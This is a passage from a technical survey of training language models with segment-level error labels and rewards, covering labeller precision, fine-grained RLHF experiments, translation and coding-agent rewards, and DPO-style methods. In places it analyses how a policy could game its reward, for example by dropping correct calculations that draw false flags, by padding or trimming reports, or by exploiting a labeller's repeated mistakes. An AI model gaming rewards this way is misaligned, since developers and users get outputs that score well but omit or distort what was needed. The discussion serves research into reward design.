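Suppose an AI labeller catches 80% of faulty segments and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on how common errors are:

precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

Here *b* is the share of segments that are faulty, *r* is the share of faulty segments that the labeller catches, and *f* is the share of clean segments that it flags. If *b* is 4%, *r* is 80% and *f* is 5%, then 40 of every 1,000 segments are faulty and the labeller catches 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 960 clean segments, so only 32 of its 80 flags are correct.

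| Faulty segments | Correct flags per 1,000 | False flags per 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 256 | 34 | 88% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 4% | 32 | 48 | 40% |
| 1% | 8 | about 50 | 14% |

The first row matches the share of false sentences in Wu and colleagues' 2023 data. The same labeller can work well on such text but be mostly wrong about a better policy's output.

Results on RAGTruth, where people marked only 3% to 4% of the words in each type of text, show the same pattern. *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured overlap with the human marks character by character.

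| Labeller | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 30.7% | 71.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 32.8% | 67.7% | 44.2% |
| o3, prompted | 43.8% | 63.2% | 51.8% |
| LettuceDetect, fine-tuned | 64.9% | 54.0% | 58.9% |
| SOPO, fine-tuned | 67.3% | 59.8% | 63.3% |

The annotators had accepted more than two-thirds of the text that GPT-5 flagged. Some of those flags may be right, because annotators miss errors. But if the annotators had marked only two-thirds of the faulty text, and GPT-5 caught the rest at the same rate, its true precision would be about 46%, so most of the text it flagged would still be correct.

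LettuceDetect's F1 on questions was 0.644 in this study and 0.833 in SHAM-Bench, on nearly the same texts. Dong and colleagues' precision and recall appear to pool the characters from all answers, so a detector's score does not rise when it correctly flags nothing in an error-free answer. Pooled figures are more useful to a developer who wants to know how many penalties will be wrong.

SOPO, the most accurate labeller in the table, is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Dong and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning. The model reads the sources and an answer, reasons step by step and lists the faulty spans. Its reward is the F1 score between those spans and the ones human annotators marked. After a poor attempt, a larger model may comment on the reasoning and ask a guiding question without revealing the human labels, and the small model tries again. The exchange ends once F1 reaches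 0.6, because training for a perfect match could teach the model to repeat the annotators' mistakes.

Reinforcement learning without feedback from the larger model reached 60.2%, and ordinary fine-tuning reached 58.7%. Most of the improvement over GPT-5 therefore came from training on RAGTruth's labels rather than from the larger model's feedback. The fine-tuned models may have learned both how to recognise errors and which errors these annotators tended to mark. On four other datasets, SOPO's average scores were 1.4 to 3.4 points above those of the version trained without feedback.

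Listing more error types in the prompt can increase false alarms. In *Rubric-as-Experts*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen3-8B to mark errors in Chinese–English translations, varying the number of error types listed. Going from a short list to the fullest one raised recall from 65.6% to 76.5% but cut precision from 14.8% to 10.9%.

To fix this, they first used a small classifier to decide which translations needed checking. It set aside 386 as error-free and was right about 350 of them. The share of translations with an error rose from 33% to 41% among those that remained, which makes flags more reliable for the same reason as in the table above. After adding steps that chose the error types for each translation, they reached a precision of 22.3% and a recall of 69.8%. They scored only the location of errors, so the results don't show whether the labeller named the right type.

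### The effect on the reward

A labeller with 40% precision can still be used for training if its false flags are random. With +1 for "no error" and −1 for "has error", the labeller in the example gives a clean segment 0.90 on average and a faulty one −0.60, a gap of 1.5 instead of the 2 it would be with perfect labels. The training signal is weaker and noisier, but across many outputs the policy still gets more reward for correct segments.

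False flags are unlikely to be random, though. Suppose one in ten of the clean sentences states a calculated ratio, and the labeller flags half of these because it can't follow the arithmetic. All 48 false flags per 1,000 segments then fall on correct ratios. The policy could avoid 48 penalties by leaving out ratios, but only 32 by fixing every error the labeller catches. A bank would then get memos with fewer false statements but no covenant calculations.

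False flags also favour shorter reports when the reward formula counts only errors, at −1 each. A flawless 200-sentence report still gets about ten penalties, which the policy can't remove by being more accurate. Writing half as much would remove half of them.

One way to reduce false alarms is to penalise a segment only if two labellers flag it. If their mistakes were independent, precision at a 4% error rate would rise from 40% to 91%, while the share of errors caught would fall from 80% to 64%. But if the second labeller repeated half of the first one's false alarms, precision would reach only 52%. Two models with similar training could easily share that many false alarms. Alternatively, people could check the flags from one labeller. This would remove the false alarms but require reading 80 of every 1,000 segments, and the eight errors the labeller missed would still be rewarded.

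### Comparison with human agreement

AI labels would be a fair substitute for human labels if they agreed with people as well as people agree with each other. None of the 2026 tests above measured both kinds of agreement on the same texts, so this section relies on rougher comparisons.

Wu and colleagues' reward models matched human labels less often than a second person did, but the models were small even for 2023. For translation, Xu, Shen and colleagues' 2026 labeller, which uses Qwen3-8B, reached a word-level F1 of 0.34 for Chinese–English and 0.33 for English–German. Almaghout and colleagues found a character-level F1 of 0.43 between professional translators for the same language pairs and year. The gap of about 0.1 is only a rough guide because the texts and units differ and Qwen3-8B is far from the strongest model available.

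GPT-5-mini's 74.9% in SHAM-Bench can't be compared with the 0.51 that translators reached when spans only had to overlap. The 74.9% is the share of human-labelled spans that GPT-5-mini at least partly marked, and it leaves out false alarms.

Matching human agreement is also a strange target when people miss so much. Suppose an annotator finds a share *q* of the errors and marks nothing else. A perfect labeller compared with that annotator would have a recall of 1 and a precision of *q*, so

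F1 = 2q / (1 + q)

If each annotator catches half of the real errors (*q* = 0.5), a perfect labeller scores 0.67 against one annotator's labels, and two annotators score 0.5 against each other. An AI labeller that scores 0.5 therefore matches human agreement but is well below the perfect labeller's score. A labeller that has learned to overlook the same errors as the annotator could score above 0.67.

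Even when an AI labeller matches the human F1, its mistakes can affect training differently. When 15 people label a dataset, their mistakes are partly independent, and a reward model trained on all their labels averages out some of those mistakes. A single AI labeller is likely to repeat the same mistake on the same kind of sentence, which gives the policy a consistent pattern to exploit. A useful comparison would have two people and the AI labeller mark the same documents, then have other reviewers judge all the marks without knowing who made them. It should report false alarms by kind of sentence as well as the overall F1.

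## Reinforcement learning experiments with segment rewards

Error labels are worth their cost only if training a policy with them produces better outputs than training it with a single score per output. In most published experiments it does, usually by a few points. The cause of this gain is harder to establish because segment rewards tend to differ from holistic ones in three ways at once: they provide more scores per output, separate kinds of error, and use labels containing information unavailable to the holistic reward model.

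### Toxicity

Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment varies little except the number of scores per output. Perspective, a toxicity classifier, scored each output either once at the end or after every sentence. The policy, GPT-2 large, continued web text that tends to provoke toxic writing. It could write at most 48 tokens, so scoring every sentence probably gave two or three scores per output instead of one.

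For each test prompt, Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations and kept the highest toxicity score. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, GPT-2 XL, so lower figures suggest more fluent writing.

| Policy | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One score per output | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One score per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Sentence rewards reduced toxicity by 0.111, almost twice the 0.062 reduction with a single score. This lead probably isn't explained by the sentence-reward policy's smaller penalty for moving away from the starting model, because its text also stayed more fluent and Wu and colleagues searched the same range of settings for both policies.

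Wu and colleagues also used Perspective to evaluate the results of this experiment, with no human judges. That is fair to both policies, since both were trained against Perspective, but some of the improvement may come from toxic text that it does not detect.

### Question answering

For the question-answering experiment, Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned T5-large on 1,000 human-written answers. For about 2,800 other questions, annotators either marked the errors in one machine-written answer or ranked four answers by overall quality. Wu and colleagues then trained one policy against the three error-specific reward models and another against the preference model. Each run took about 15 hours on two GPUs.

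The policy trained with segment rewards wrote answers averaging 99 tokens, or roughly 75 words. Wu and colleagues don't name the unit, but it is very unlikely to be words, because the policy could write at most 200 tokens and averaged 179 in one test.

The first column of scores below shows the share of sentence pieces that the relevance model classified as error-free. The second shows the share of sentences that the factual model classified as error-free. ROUGE measures overlap with a human-written answer. All figures are averages over three training runs.

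| Policy | Relevant | Factual | Completeness score | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on 1,000 answers | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 | 48.96 |
| Fine-tuned on all 3,853 answers | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.044 | 49.63 |
| Preference reward | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 | 49.84 |
| Segment rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 49.93 |

The first three measures favour the policy trained with segment rewards, because the reward models that produce those scores were also used to train it. The preference policy had no chance to adapt to their scoring, including any flaws in it. ROUGE is independent of both reward schemes, and the two policies differ on it by only 0.09 points.

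Reinforcement learning with segment rewards made the policy more factual and complete, but no more relevant, even as scored by the reward models used to train it. The relevance reward did prevent the loss of relevance that came with preference training.

### Human judgements of the answers

Human judges provide a better test. Wu and colleagues asked the group of workers who had labelled the training data to mark errors in answers to 200 test questions. The workers found fewer factual and relevance errors with segment rewards than with the preference reward. The policy trained with the preference reward made more relevance errors than the policy it started from.

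Workers also compared pairs of answers. The last column below gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if a coin toss had decided each non-tied comparison.

| Segment rewards compared with | Better | Tie | Worse | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-answer policy, completeness | 46 | 131 | 23 | 1% |
| 3,853-answer policy, completeness | 44 | 122 | 34 | 31% |
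| Preference policy, completeness | 39 | 142 | 19 | 1% |
| Preference policy, overall quality | 61 | 90 | 49 | 29% |

The counts in the last row assume that this comparison used the same 200 questions. Wu and colleagues report only percentages for it, 30.5% better and 24.5% worse, but both correspond to whole numbers out of 200.

The improvement in completeness over the preference policy is therefore probably real. The evidence is too weak to show that people preferred the answers overall, or that the answers were more complete than those of the policy fine-tuned on every human-written answer.

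Matching the policy trained on the full set of written answers would still be useful, because that policy's training data took longer to produce. People needed about 15 minutes to write an answer and 6 minutes to mark the errors in one. At those rates, the data for the policy with segment rewards took about 535 hours, and the full set of written answers took about 960.

The preference policy was also a weak baseline, because its reward model did little better than guessing and much of the policy's training signal was noise. A preference model trained on more data might have closed part of the gap without any error labels.

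### Weights and missing reward models

The result also depends on the reward weights. Wu and colleagues trained more policies with different weights for relevance, keeping the weights for facts at 0.5 and completeness at 0.3.

| Relevance weight | Length (tokens) | Relevant | Factual | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |
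| 0.2 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 |

Only the middle setting beats the preference policy on all three measures. With a weight of 0.4, the answers score worse on facts and completeness, and with 0.2 they score worse on relevance. Changing one weight by 0.1 moves the factual score by 4 to 6 points, which is more than the 3.5-point difference between segment and preference rewards.

A bank that wanted short memos could use this sensitivity, but it would have to decide how many extra false statements to accept in return. Wu and colleagues read 30 sets of answers and found that 24 followed the pattern in the table.

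They also removed each reward model in turn, testing the policies on 500 development questions.

| Reward models | Length (tokens) | Relevant | Factual | Completeness score | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 | 43.13 |
| All three | 102 | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 44.29 |
| No relevance model | 179 | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 38.52 |
| No factual model | 78 | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 43.18 |
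| No completeness model | 94 | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 43.61 |

Training without the factual model left the policy less accurate than it was at the start. Improving relevance and completeness evidently doesn't also improve accuracy.

The policy without the relevance model shows the loan memo's padding problem in a real experiment. Its share of factual sentences fell from 82.5% to 77.1%. With +1 for a clean sentence and −1 for a false one, the average reward per sentence fell from 0.65 to 0.54. But its answers were 76% longer, so its total factual reward probably rose, by about 47% if the number of sentences grew in proportion.

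The rewards also conflict when all three reward models are used together. The relevance reward rose quickly for the first 250 training steps and then declined, while the completeness reward fell at first and rose later. Stopping training early would therefore produce a noticeably different policy than training for longer.

### Translation

In a second test of reward density, Ramos and colleagues compared their severity-weighted token rewards with a single score per translation that averages the severities of the same xCOMET error spans. The resulting policies had the following COMET-22 scores.

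| Policy and test set | Fine-tuning only | One score per translation | Score per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB 1.3B, English–German, 2018 | 87.18 | 87.10 | 88.27 |
| NLLB 1.3B, German–English, 2018 | 87.22 | 87.21 | 87.91 |
| NLLB 1.3B, English–French, 2017 | 86.01 | 86.08 | 87.17 |
| NLLB 1.3B, French–English, 2017 | 88.22 | 88.31 | 88.46 |
| Tower 7B, English–German, 2024 | 72.18 | 72.41 | 74.66 |
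| Gemma 2 9B, English–German, 2024 | 69.86 | 70.39 | 71.12 |

The token-level reward beat the single score in every comparison, by between 0.15 and 2.25 points, while the single score barely improved on fine-tuning. These results used the best of five severity scales. With standard MQM weights, the token-level reward scored 0.11 points lower than the single score on the English–French data, so its advantage depended on finding a suitable scale.

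The gain from token scores also depended on the training algorithm. On the same data, replacing one score per output with token scores raised COMET-22 by 1.09 points under PPO but only 0.17 points under REINFORCE, a simpler method.

Token-level rewards made little difference when they were based on BLEU, an older measure that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference. Ramos and colleagues compared a single BLEU reward with token-level rewards based on the BLEU of the partial translation. In seven tests, the two versions never differed by more than 0.16 points of COMET-22, and neither was consistently ahead. BLEU doesn't distinguish a harmless synonym from a mistranslation, so computing it more often adds little information about where the errors are.

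Scores generally improved, but in both French tests the token-level xCOMET reward lowered chrF, a measure of shared character sequences, by 6 to 8 points, even though BLEU rose. Ramos and colleagues suggest that the policy focused on tokens at the expense of characters, but chrF did not drop this way in the German tests.

Professional translators rated the 2018 translations less favorably than COMET-22 did. On 200 of them, two translators gave the token-level policy an average of 61.5 out of 100, the sentence-level policy 62.2, and fine-tuning alone 59.4. On the 2024 data, which has longer passages, the Tower policy scored 82.6 with token rewards, 2.3 points higher than with sentence rewards. The gap was larger for longer passages, as the credit assignment argument predicts.

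These human comparisons don't isolate density, though, because the sentence-level policies used xCOMET's own overall score instead of an average of its error spans.

### Rewards from written criticism

*TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) used labels that have locations but no error types. GPT-4o reasoned about each output, wrote a short critique and picked out the phrases that most helped or harmed the output. For summaries, it picked at most two of each. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model then learned to produce both the critique and the phrases. During PPO training, each token in a good phrase received a reward of +1, each token in a poor phrase −1, and all others zero.

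The policies were 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The table below gives ROUGE-L against human summaries of Reddit posts, the average share of Python problems solved on four test sets, and the AlpacaEval 2.0 score.

| Training | Summaries | Code | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.195 | 61.1% | 22.6% |
| PPO, one score per output | 0.262 | 62.5% | 32.4% |
| PPO, step-level scores | 0.254 | 60.3% | – |
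| Phrase rewards, no reasoning before labelling | 0.275 | 59.2% | 28.6% |
| Phrase rewards, full method | 0.291 | 66.1% | 34.7% |

The full method did best on all three tasks. It also beat PPO on a second model, Mistral 7B, where the AlpacaEval score rose from 19.6% to 29.4%. Some of the gains are small. On HumanEval, one of the four code tests, the improvement from 64.6% to 67.7% amounts to five more problems out of 164.

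The other rows are less encouraging for dense rewards. Step-level scores did worse than a single score on both tasks where Wang and colleagues tried them. Phrase rewards did worse than a single score on code and AlpacaEval when GPT-4o labelled the phrases without reasoning first. On code, the model trained with those phrase rewards did slightly worse than even the original model.

In a further test on summaries, Wang and colleagues made the reward even denser by labelling about 70% of tokens, compared with 30% in the full method. ROUGE-L was 0.196, almost the same as before reinforcement learning. They explain that most of the extra labels fell on function words like "the" and "of", which added noise.

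Wang and colleagues' theoretical argument for dense rewards also depends on the choice of λ. They calculate that with a λ of 0.95 and no discounting, a difference in quality 20 tokens before the end affects the advantage 2.8 times as strongly when the reward arrives at that token as when it arrives at the end. But developers can choose λ to suit the reward, and at 0.99, the value Wu and colleagues found best for holistic rewards, the ratio is only 1.2.

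The phrase labels contained many errors. Measured against GPT-4o's marks, the reward model's precision on harmful tokens was 84% for code, 58% for summaries and 46% for general questions. The policy still improved on general questions, even though more than half of the penalized tokens were ones GPT-4o had not marked as harmful. As with random false alarms from an AI labeller, the errors seem to have weakened the signal without reversing it.

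Code labels were probably more accurate because GPT-4o had the test results and error messages when it wrote its critiques. That makes the comparison with PPO hard to interpret, because a critique such as "this function fails on an empty list" contains more information than an overall score, regardless of where in the output the reward is applied.

### Penalties based on measured consequences

Developers usually choose error weights by judgement or trial and error. *SyncPlan*, a 2026 system for coordinating several language models, is typical. *SyncPlan* (2026) sets a penalty of 1.0 for a deadlock, 0.3 for an instruction with an invalid meaning, and up to 0.1 for faulty syntax. *FLARE* (2026) instead bases penalties for coding agents on how often each kind of error precedes failure. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs tests over many steps, and the method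 works as follows:

1. **Trace failures backwards.** An offline labeller reads a failed attempt along with the correct solution and the failing tests. It works back from the failure to the earliest step that explains it, much as a reviewer would trace the false verdict in the loan memo to the misread debt figure. Each step gets a severity (safe, trivial or critical), and each faulty one gets at least one of 16 error types, such as misunderstood requirements or missing validation.
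2. **Insert errors into successful attempts.** The agent then continues several times from each inserted error. If it rarely recovers, the error counts as critical.
3. **Train a small reward model.** A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model learns to predict the severity and type of an error and explain it. It sees only the task, the current step and earlier steps, because the correct solution won't be available in use.
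4. **Calculate the penalty.** The agent restarts from many labelled steps to measure how often it succeeds after each severity and type. These rates determine two weights:

severity weight = max(0, (failure rate at this severity − usual failure rate) / usual failure rate)

type weight = max(0, (usual success rate − success rate after this type) / usual success rate)

Suppose agents succeed 40% of the time overall, fail 90% of the time after a critical step, and succeed 10% of the time after misunderstanding the requirements. The severity weight is (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.6 = 0.5, and the type weight is (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 0.75. The penalty is their product, 0.375, before further adjustments. An error type that doesn't reduce the success rate gets no penalty, even if it looks serious.

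Setting weights from success rates is more principled than using any fixed scale, but the rates reflect correlations as well as the effects of errors. If agents mostly misread requirements on difficult tasks, the weight for that error type will partly reflect task difficulty. A bank would also struggle to measure similar rates for memos, because it can't replay a loan decision hundreds of times with and without each error.

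Some of the adjustments would work poorly for inherited errors. *FLARE* gives later steps more weight and multiplies the penalty when the same type of error recurs, by 2 for the second occurrence and 4 for the third. If a developer applied both rules to the memo and gave all three false statements the same type and severity, the factors would be 0.61 for S2 (the misread figure), 1.7 for S4 and 4 for S6. The false conclusion in S6 would then count 6.6 times as much as the mistake that caused it.

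In the training experiment, the imbalance matters less because *FLARE* averages the step scores instead of applying each one to its own step. It adds 1 to the average if the final code passes the tests, then trains the policy with ordinary GRPO. Credit assignment is therefore as coarse as with a holistic reward, despite the detailed labels.

The baseline in this experiment used only the pass or fail result. Both runs started from the same model and used the same data, number of attempts and training settings. The four benchmarks measure the percentage of software problems that the agent solves.

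| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail only | 57.4% | 27.6% | 42.0% | 24.1% |
| With step labels | 60.2% | 31.6% | 44.7% | 28.5% |

The average rose by 3.5 points, from 37.8% to 41.2%. *FLARE* reports one figure per benchmark without error bars, so random variation between training runs could account for some of the gain, although all four results improved. The scores come from tests of the final code, so the policy could not raise them merely by earning high rewards from its reward model.

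The outputs were also far longer than those in the question-answering experiment. In separate tests that used the reward model to correct agents as they worked, attempts averaged about 58 turns and 12,500 tokens of agent output.

GRPO likely explains part of the gain. If every attempt at a hard task fails, a pass-or-fail reward is the same for all of them, so the policy learns nothing from it. Step labels still rank the failed attempts. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so tiny differences produce advantages as large as big differences would. For example, two failed attempts with step scores of −0.01 and −0.02 get advantages of +1 and −1. On the hardest tasks, the policy therefore learns only from the reward model's scores.

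The step labels appear to be reasonably accurate. Three software engineers and GPT-5 checked 608 of them and, after settling disagreements, found that 37 (6%) had the wrong severity. They judged 14 of 163 critical labels too harsh. Agreement was better than on free-form text, perhaps because a test failure is firmer evidence than a reader's opinion.

### Typed penalties in other systems

Rules can also detect some errors without a reward model. In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026), the rules for a coding agent assign −0.5 to a turn with a tool error and up to −0.5 to an excessively long turn. The training code adds these penalties, limits the sum to −0.25, and applies it to every token in the turn. The reward is dense and uses separate error types, but the limit removes most of the distinction between them. A turn with a tool error gets −0.25 whether or not it is also too long.

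*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), on Xiaomi's large open-weight model, describes a way to penalise faulty segments without making training harsher overall. Rules flag malformed output and incorrect tool calls. If a flagged segment belongs to a successful attempt, the method moves some of its positive advantage to the unflagged tokens. For example, if 100 tokens each have an advantage of 1 and the rules cancel it for ten of them, the other 90 each end up with about 1.11. In failed attempts, the flagged tokens get a larger penalty and the rest get a smaller one. This rebalancing prevents the extra penalties from making the policy's choices increasingly random.

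The same redistribution could help with a loan memo. If S2 lost its share of a good memo's reward, S1 and S5 would gain a little, rather than the whole memo losing reward. Redistribution would not stop extra sentences from adding extra reward, because that problem arises before the advantages are calculated.

Other systems use error types without dense rewards. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to describe images. A judge compares each caption with a reference, lists the claims on which they differ, and records each error with a severity that can depend on its type. The method combines the errors into one score per caption. When the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral score, so the policy can't get the maximum score just because the judge had nothing to compare.

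Using a single score also reduces the policy's incentive to pad its output. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that policies trained with dense rewards frequently repeat early steps known to earn partial credit.

### Density, error types and extra information

The experiments differ in what they held constant.

| Comparison | Density of reward | Error types | Information in the labels |
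|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, toxicity | Higher | One in both | Same |
| Wu and colleagues, question answering | Higher | Added | Different |
| Ramos and colleagues, xCOMET error spans | Higher | Same severities | Same |
| Ramos and colleagues, BLEU | Higher | None | Same |
| Wang and colleagues against PPO | Higher | None | Different |
| *FLARE* against pass or fail | Same | Added | More |

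Three comparisons isolate the effect of reward density. Two used scorers that can detect toxic or mistranslated text, and both showed gains. The third used BLEU, which is much worse at detecting errors, and gave a null result. But all three used short outputs, and credit assignment should matter more in long ones.

None of the comparisons changes only the error types. The closest evidence is a test in which *FLARE* ranked 18,000 finished attempts by its scores. The full score placed a successful attempt above a failed one 75.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leaving out the type weight but keeping severity reduced this to 71.1%. When *FLARE* used the scores to select training examples for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, leaving out the type weight lowered the average share of problems solved from 34.4% to 31.9%. Random selection gave 28.9%.

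These results suggest that error types add information beyond severity, at least in code. They don't show that a policy learns more from separate rewards for each type than from a good overall score.

A direct test would need four policies trained on the same labels. Two would receive a reward at each segment, and two would receive the total at the end. In each pair, one policy's reward would weight each error type differently, and the other's would weight them all equally. Wu and colleagues released their data and code, so researchers could run this experiment on short answers without collecting new labels.

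### When detailed feedback makes a reward model worse

Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, expected detailed feedback to improve reward models for image generation, partly because of Wu and colleagues' results. They found instead that it made the models worse at predicting real human preferences.

The study used about 5,000 images generated by DALL-E and Stable Diffusion from 1,300 prompts. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4. The simple reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. The detailed one first predicted up to twelve properties, including whether the image was distorted or photorealistic and whether it matched the objects and actions in the prompt. A second stage combined these predictions into one score with a weighted sum.

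On new images, the simple model matched human ratings better than the detailed model did. It was also cheaper to train, if each property costs as much to label as an overall rating. Adding properties about the prompt to those about image quality improved the detailed model, but it still did worse than the simple one.

This result doesn't transfer directly to segment rewards. The detailed labels described whole images and didn't mark locations within them. An AI model supplied these labels, while people supplied the overall ratings, and the reward models were also tested on predicting those ratings. Collins and colleagues evaluated the reward models' predictions and used the models to choose among finished images, but they didn't use reinforcement learning.

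The design has the same weakness as a weighted sum of error types, which is that the final score can reflect only the properties on the list. If people like an image for its composition and composition isn't on the list, the detailed model can't learn that preference, whereas a model trained on overall ratings can. A bank's reviewers might reject memos that bury the covenant breach on the last page. If the bank's error types cover only false, irrelevant and missing statements, those memos will still get good segment rewards.

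Collins and colleagues built an artificial task in which they knew exactly which properties determined the preferred image, and found that detailed feedback could do better than overall ratings. Before training, a bank could similarly check its list of error types by testing how well the labels predict which of two memos its reviewers prefer.

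## Experiments that train on error labels without a reward model

A developer can train the policy directly on texts with marked errors, without training a reward model first. This is simpler and leaves no learned scorer for the policy to exploit, but the labels cover only existing text.

The best-known method that trains on human judgements without a reward model is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It uses pairs of whole answers:

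loss = −log σ( β · [ log( P_policy(better) / P_start(better) ) − log( P_policy(worse) / P_start(worse) ) ] )

This is the usual loss for a preference reward model, except that the reward is now how much more probable an answer is under the policy than under the starting model. *PORT* (2026) gives the common reason for choosing DPO, which is that training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning is complex and unstable. Like holistic RLHF, DPO does not show the policy which part of the worse answer was at fault. The methods below add that information.

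### Fine-tuning on marked translations

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned translation models on competition entries in which professional translators had marked the errors. Their method, Training with Annotations, treats the parts of a translation differently:

- **Error spans.** The loss is −|w| · log(1 − p_span), where p_span is the probability of the whole span and w is its severity weight (0.1, 1 or 5).
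- **Correct text before the first error.** The loss is −log *p* for each token, as in ordinary fine-tuning, so the model learns to imitate this text.
- **Correct text after the first error.** There is no loss, because this text continues from a mistake that the trained model should no longer make.

Suppose a policy gives the three tokens of "$18m" in the loan memo probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.95. The span then has a probability of 0.43 and, as a major error, a loss of 2.8. Lowering the probability of "18" to 0.05 cuts the loss to 0.2 without changing the probabilities of "$" and "m". A separate penalty on each token would have lowered those too.

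The loss also approaches zero as the span becomes improbable. Zhang and colleagues tried minimising log p_span instead, which has no lower bound, and got much worse translations.

The models had 602 million parameters and were trained on about 59,000 translations, averaging roughly 40 tokens each. The table shows the results as parts of the method are added one at a time. MetricX is an automatic measure of translation quality, and lower scores are better.

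| Training | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.20 | 4.94 |
| DPO, with pairs ranked by total error score | 3.79 | 4.07 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on all the text | 3.57 | 4.25 |
| Leaving out error spans | 3.49 | 4.12 |
| Penalising error spans | 3.33 | 4.09 |
| Also ignoring correct text after the first error | 2.94 | 4.09 |

In English–German, about 60% of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning came from ignoring text after the first error. In Chinese–English, about 80% came from leaving out the error spans. The labels therefore helped mostly by marking text the model should not imitate, and the penalties added less.

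When Zhang and colleagues added human reference translations to the data, a cruder use of the labels did nearly as well as the full method. Fine-tuning only on the references and error-free entries scored 2.95 and 4.00, compared with 2.88 and 3.97 for the full method.

Nearly all long documents contain an error, so that filter would leave almost none to train on. Ignoring text after the first error would also waste correct sentences. In a 200-sentence report where each sentence has a 2% chance of being wrong, the policy would imitate only about 48 of the 196 correct sentences on average.

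No people judged these translations. MetricX was trained on the same annotations, which may favour the method, but COMET-20, which was not trained on them, also scored the method above ordinary fine-tuning in both languages.

### Labels from users' replies

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen team, trains coding agents directly on labels drawn from software engineers' conversations with a coding assistant. A reply such as "no, revert it" counts against the assistant's previous response, while moving on to a new request can count in its favour. A Qwen model labelled about 536,000 rounds this way. Excluding opening requests, 20% of the rounds were negative, 3.5% were positive and the rest were neutral.

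Each span is the agent's whole response to one request. The method, Span-KTO, takes the log of the ratio between the span's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model, then subtracts a running average to get *a*. The loss is −σ(βa) for a positive span and −σ(−βa) for a negative one, each multiplied by a constant. Because the sigmoid σ flattens at both ends, a span has little further effect on training once its probability has moved far enough. Neutral text gets the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

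Span-KTO raised the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% with ordinary fine-tuning to 59.8%. On the company's own Aone-bench, the share rose from 14.8% to 28.1%.

Simply leaving out the negative responses lowered the agent's average on three SWE-bench tests to 37.2%, from 41.8% when it imitated everything. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with error spans, probably because their spans contained little besides the mistake, whereas a negative coding response can include dozens of sound steps.

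The Qwen model also recorded reasons for rejection, such as execution errors and misunderstandings, but the loss uses only positive and negative labels. The results therefore do not measure the value of error types.

### Rewriting the disliked spans

A penalty tells the policy what not to write but not what to write instead. CH-Wang and colleagues supply the missing half by having the model correct its own answers, guided by their annotators' highlights and reasons:

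1. Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote the answer, receives the feedback and the source document. It rewrites one disliked span at a time, from left to right.
2. Each version and the one before it become a preference pair, with the newer version as the better answer.
3. The policy trains on these pairs with DPO or a similar loss.

The 277 labelled answers produced 1,303 pairs. CH-Wang and colleagues built pairs in several ways, trained policies on them, and compared the policies using Elo scores based on people's choices between their answers. A gap of 100 Elo points means the stronger policy should win about 64% of comparisons.

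| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 |
| Ordinary comparisons of two answers | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and its first edit | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and its final rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Neighbouring versions, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 |
| Neighbouring versions, all pairs | 1,303 | 1634 |

The gap of 169 points between the full method and ordinary comparisons corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 4 to 247 points) because the scores are based on 263 judgements of answers to 40 prompts. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gap was 253 points, based on 2,898 comparisons.

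Training on all the intermediate versions scored only 22 points more than training on the original and final versions, and the difference was not significant. The loan memo illustrates one possible reason. After the first factual edit, S2 would give the correct debt of $28m, but S4 would still calculate the ratio from $18m. The method would label the new memo as better even though it contradicts itself. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such inconsistencies may make intermediate versions worse than the original.

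DPO can also fail when trained on neighbouring versions. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so the policy can reduce it by making both less probable, as long as the worse one falls faster. When the answers share nearly all their words, this can lower the probability of good text along with the bad. CH-Wang and colleagues report that DPO training on these pairs could degenerate catastrophically. They used a validation set to choose the loss for each type of data, and APO-down, a variant suited to closely matched pairs, performed best for all the rewrites.

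The experiment doesn't show how much the human labels contributed, because it didn't include a policy trained on rewrites made without those labels. Some of the gain could come from giving the model a second attempt with access to the source document.

*RLHF-V* (2023) avoids this ambiguity by asking people to write corrections to false segments of image descriptions. It claims that pairing the original and corrected descriptions prevents reward hacking because they differ in facts and not in style. This removes style as a misleading cue, but correcting text takes more work than highlighting it.

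### HaluQuestQA and error-guided rewriting

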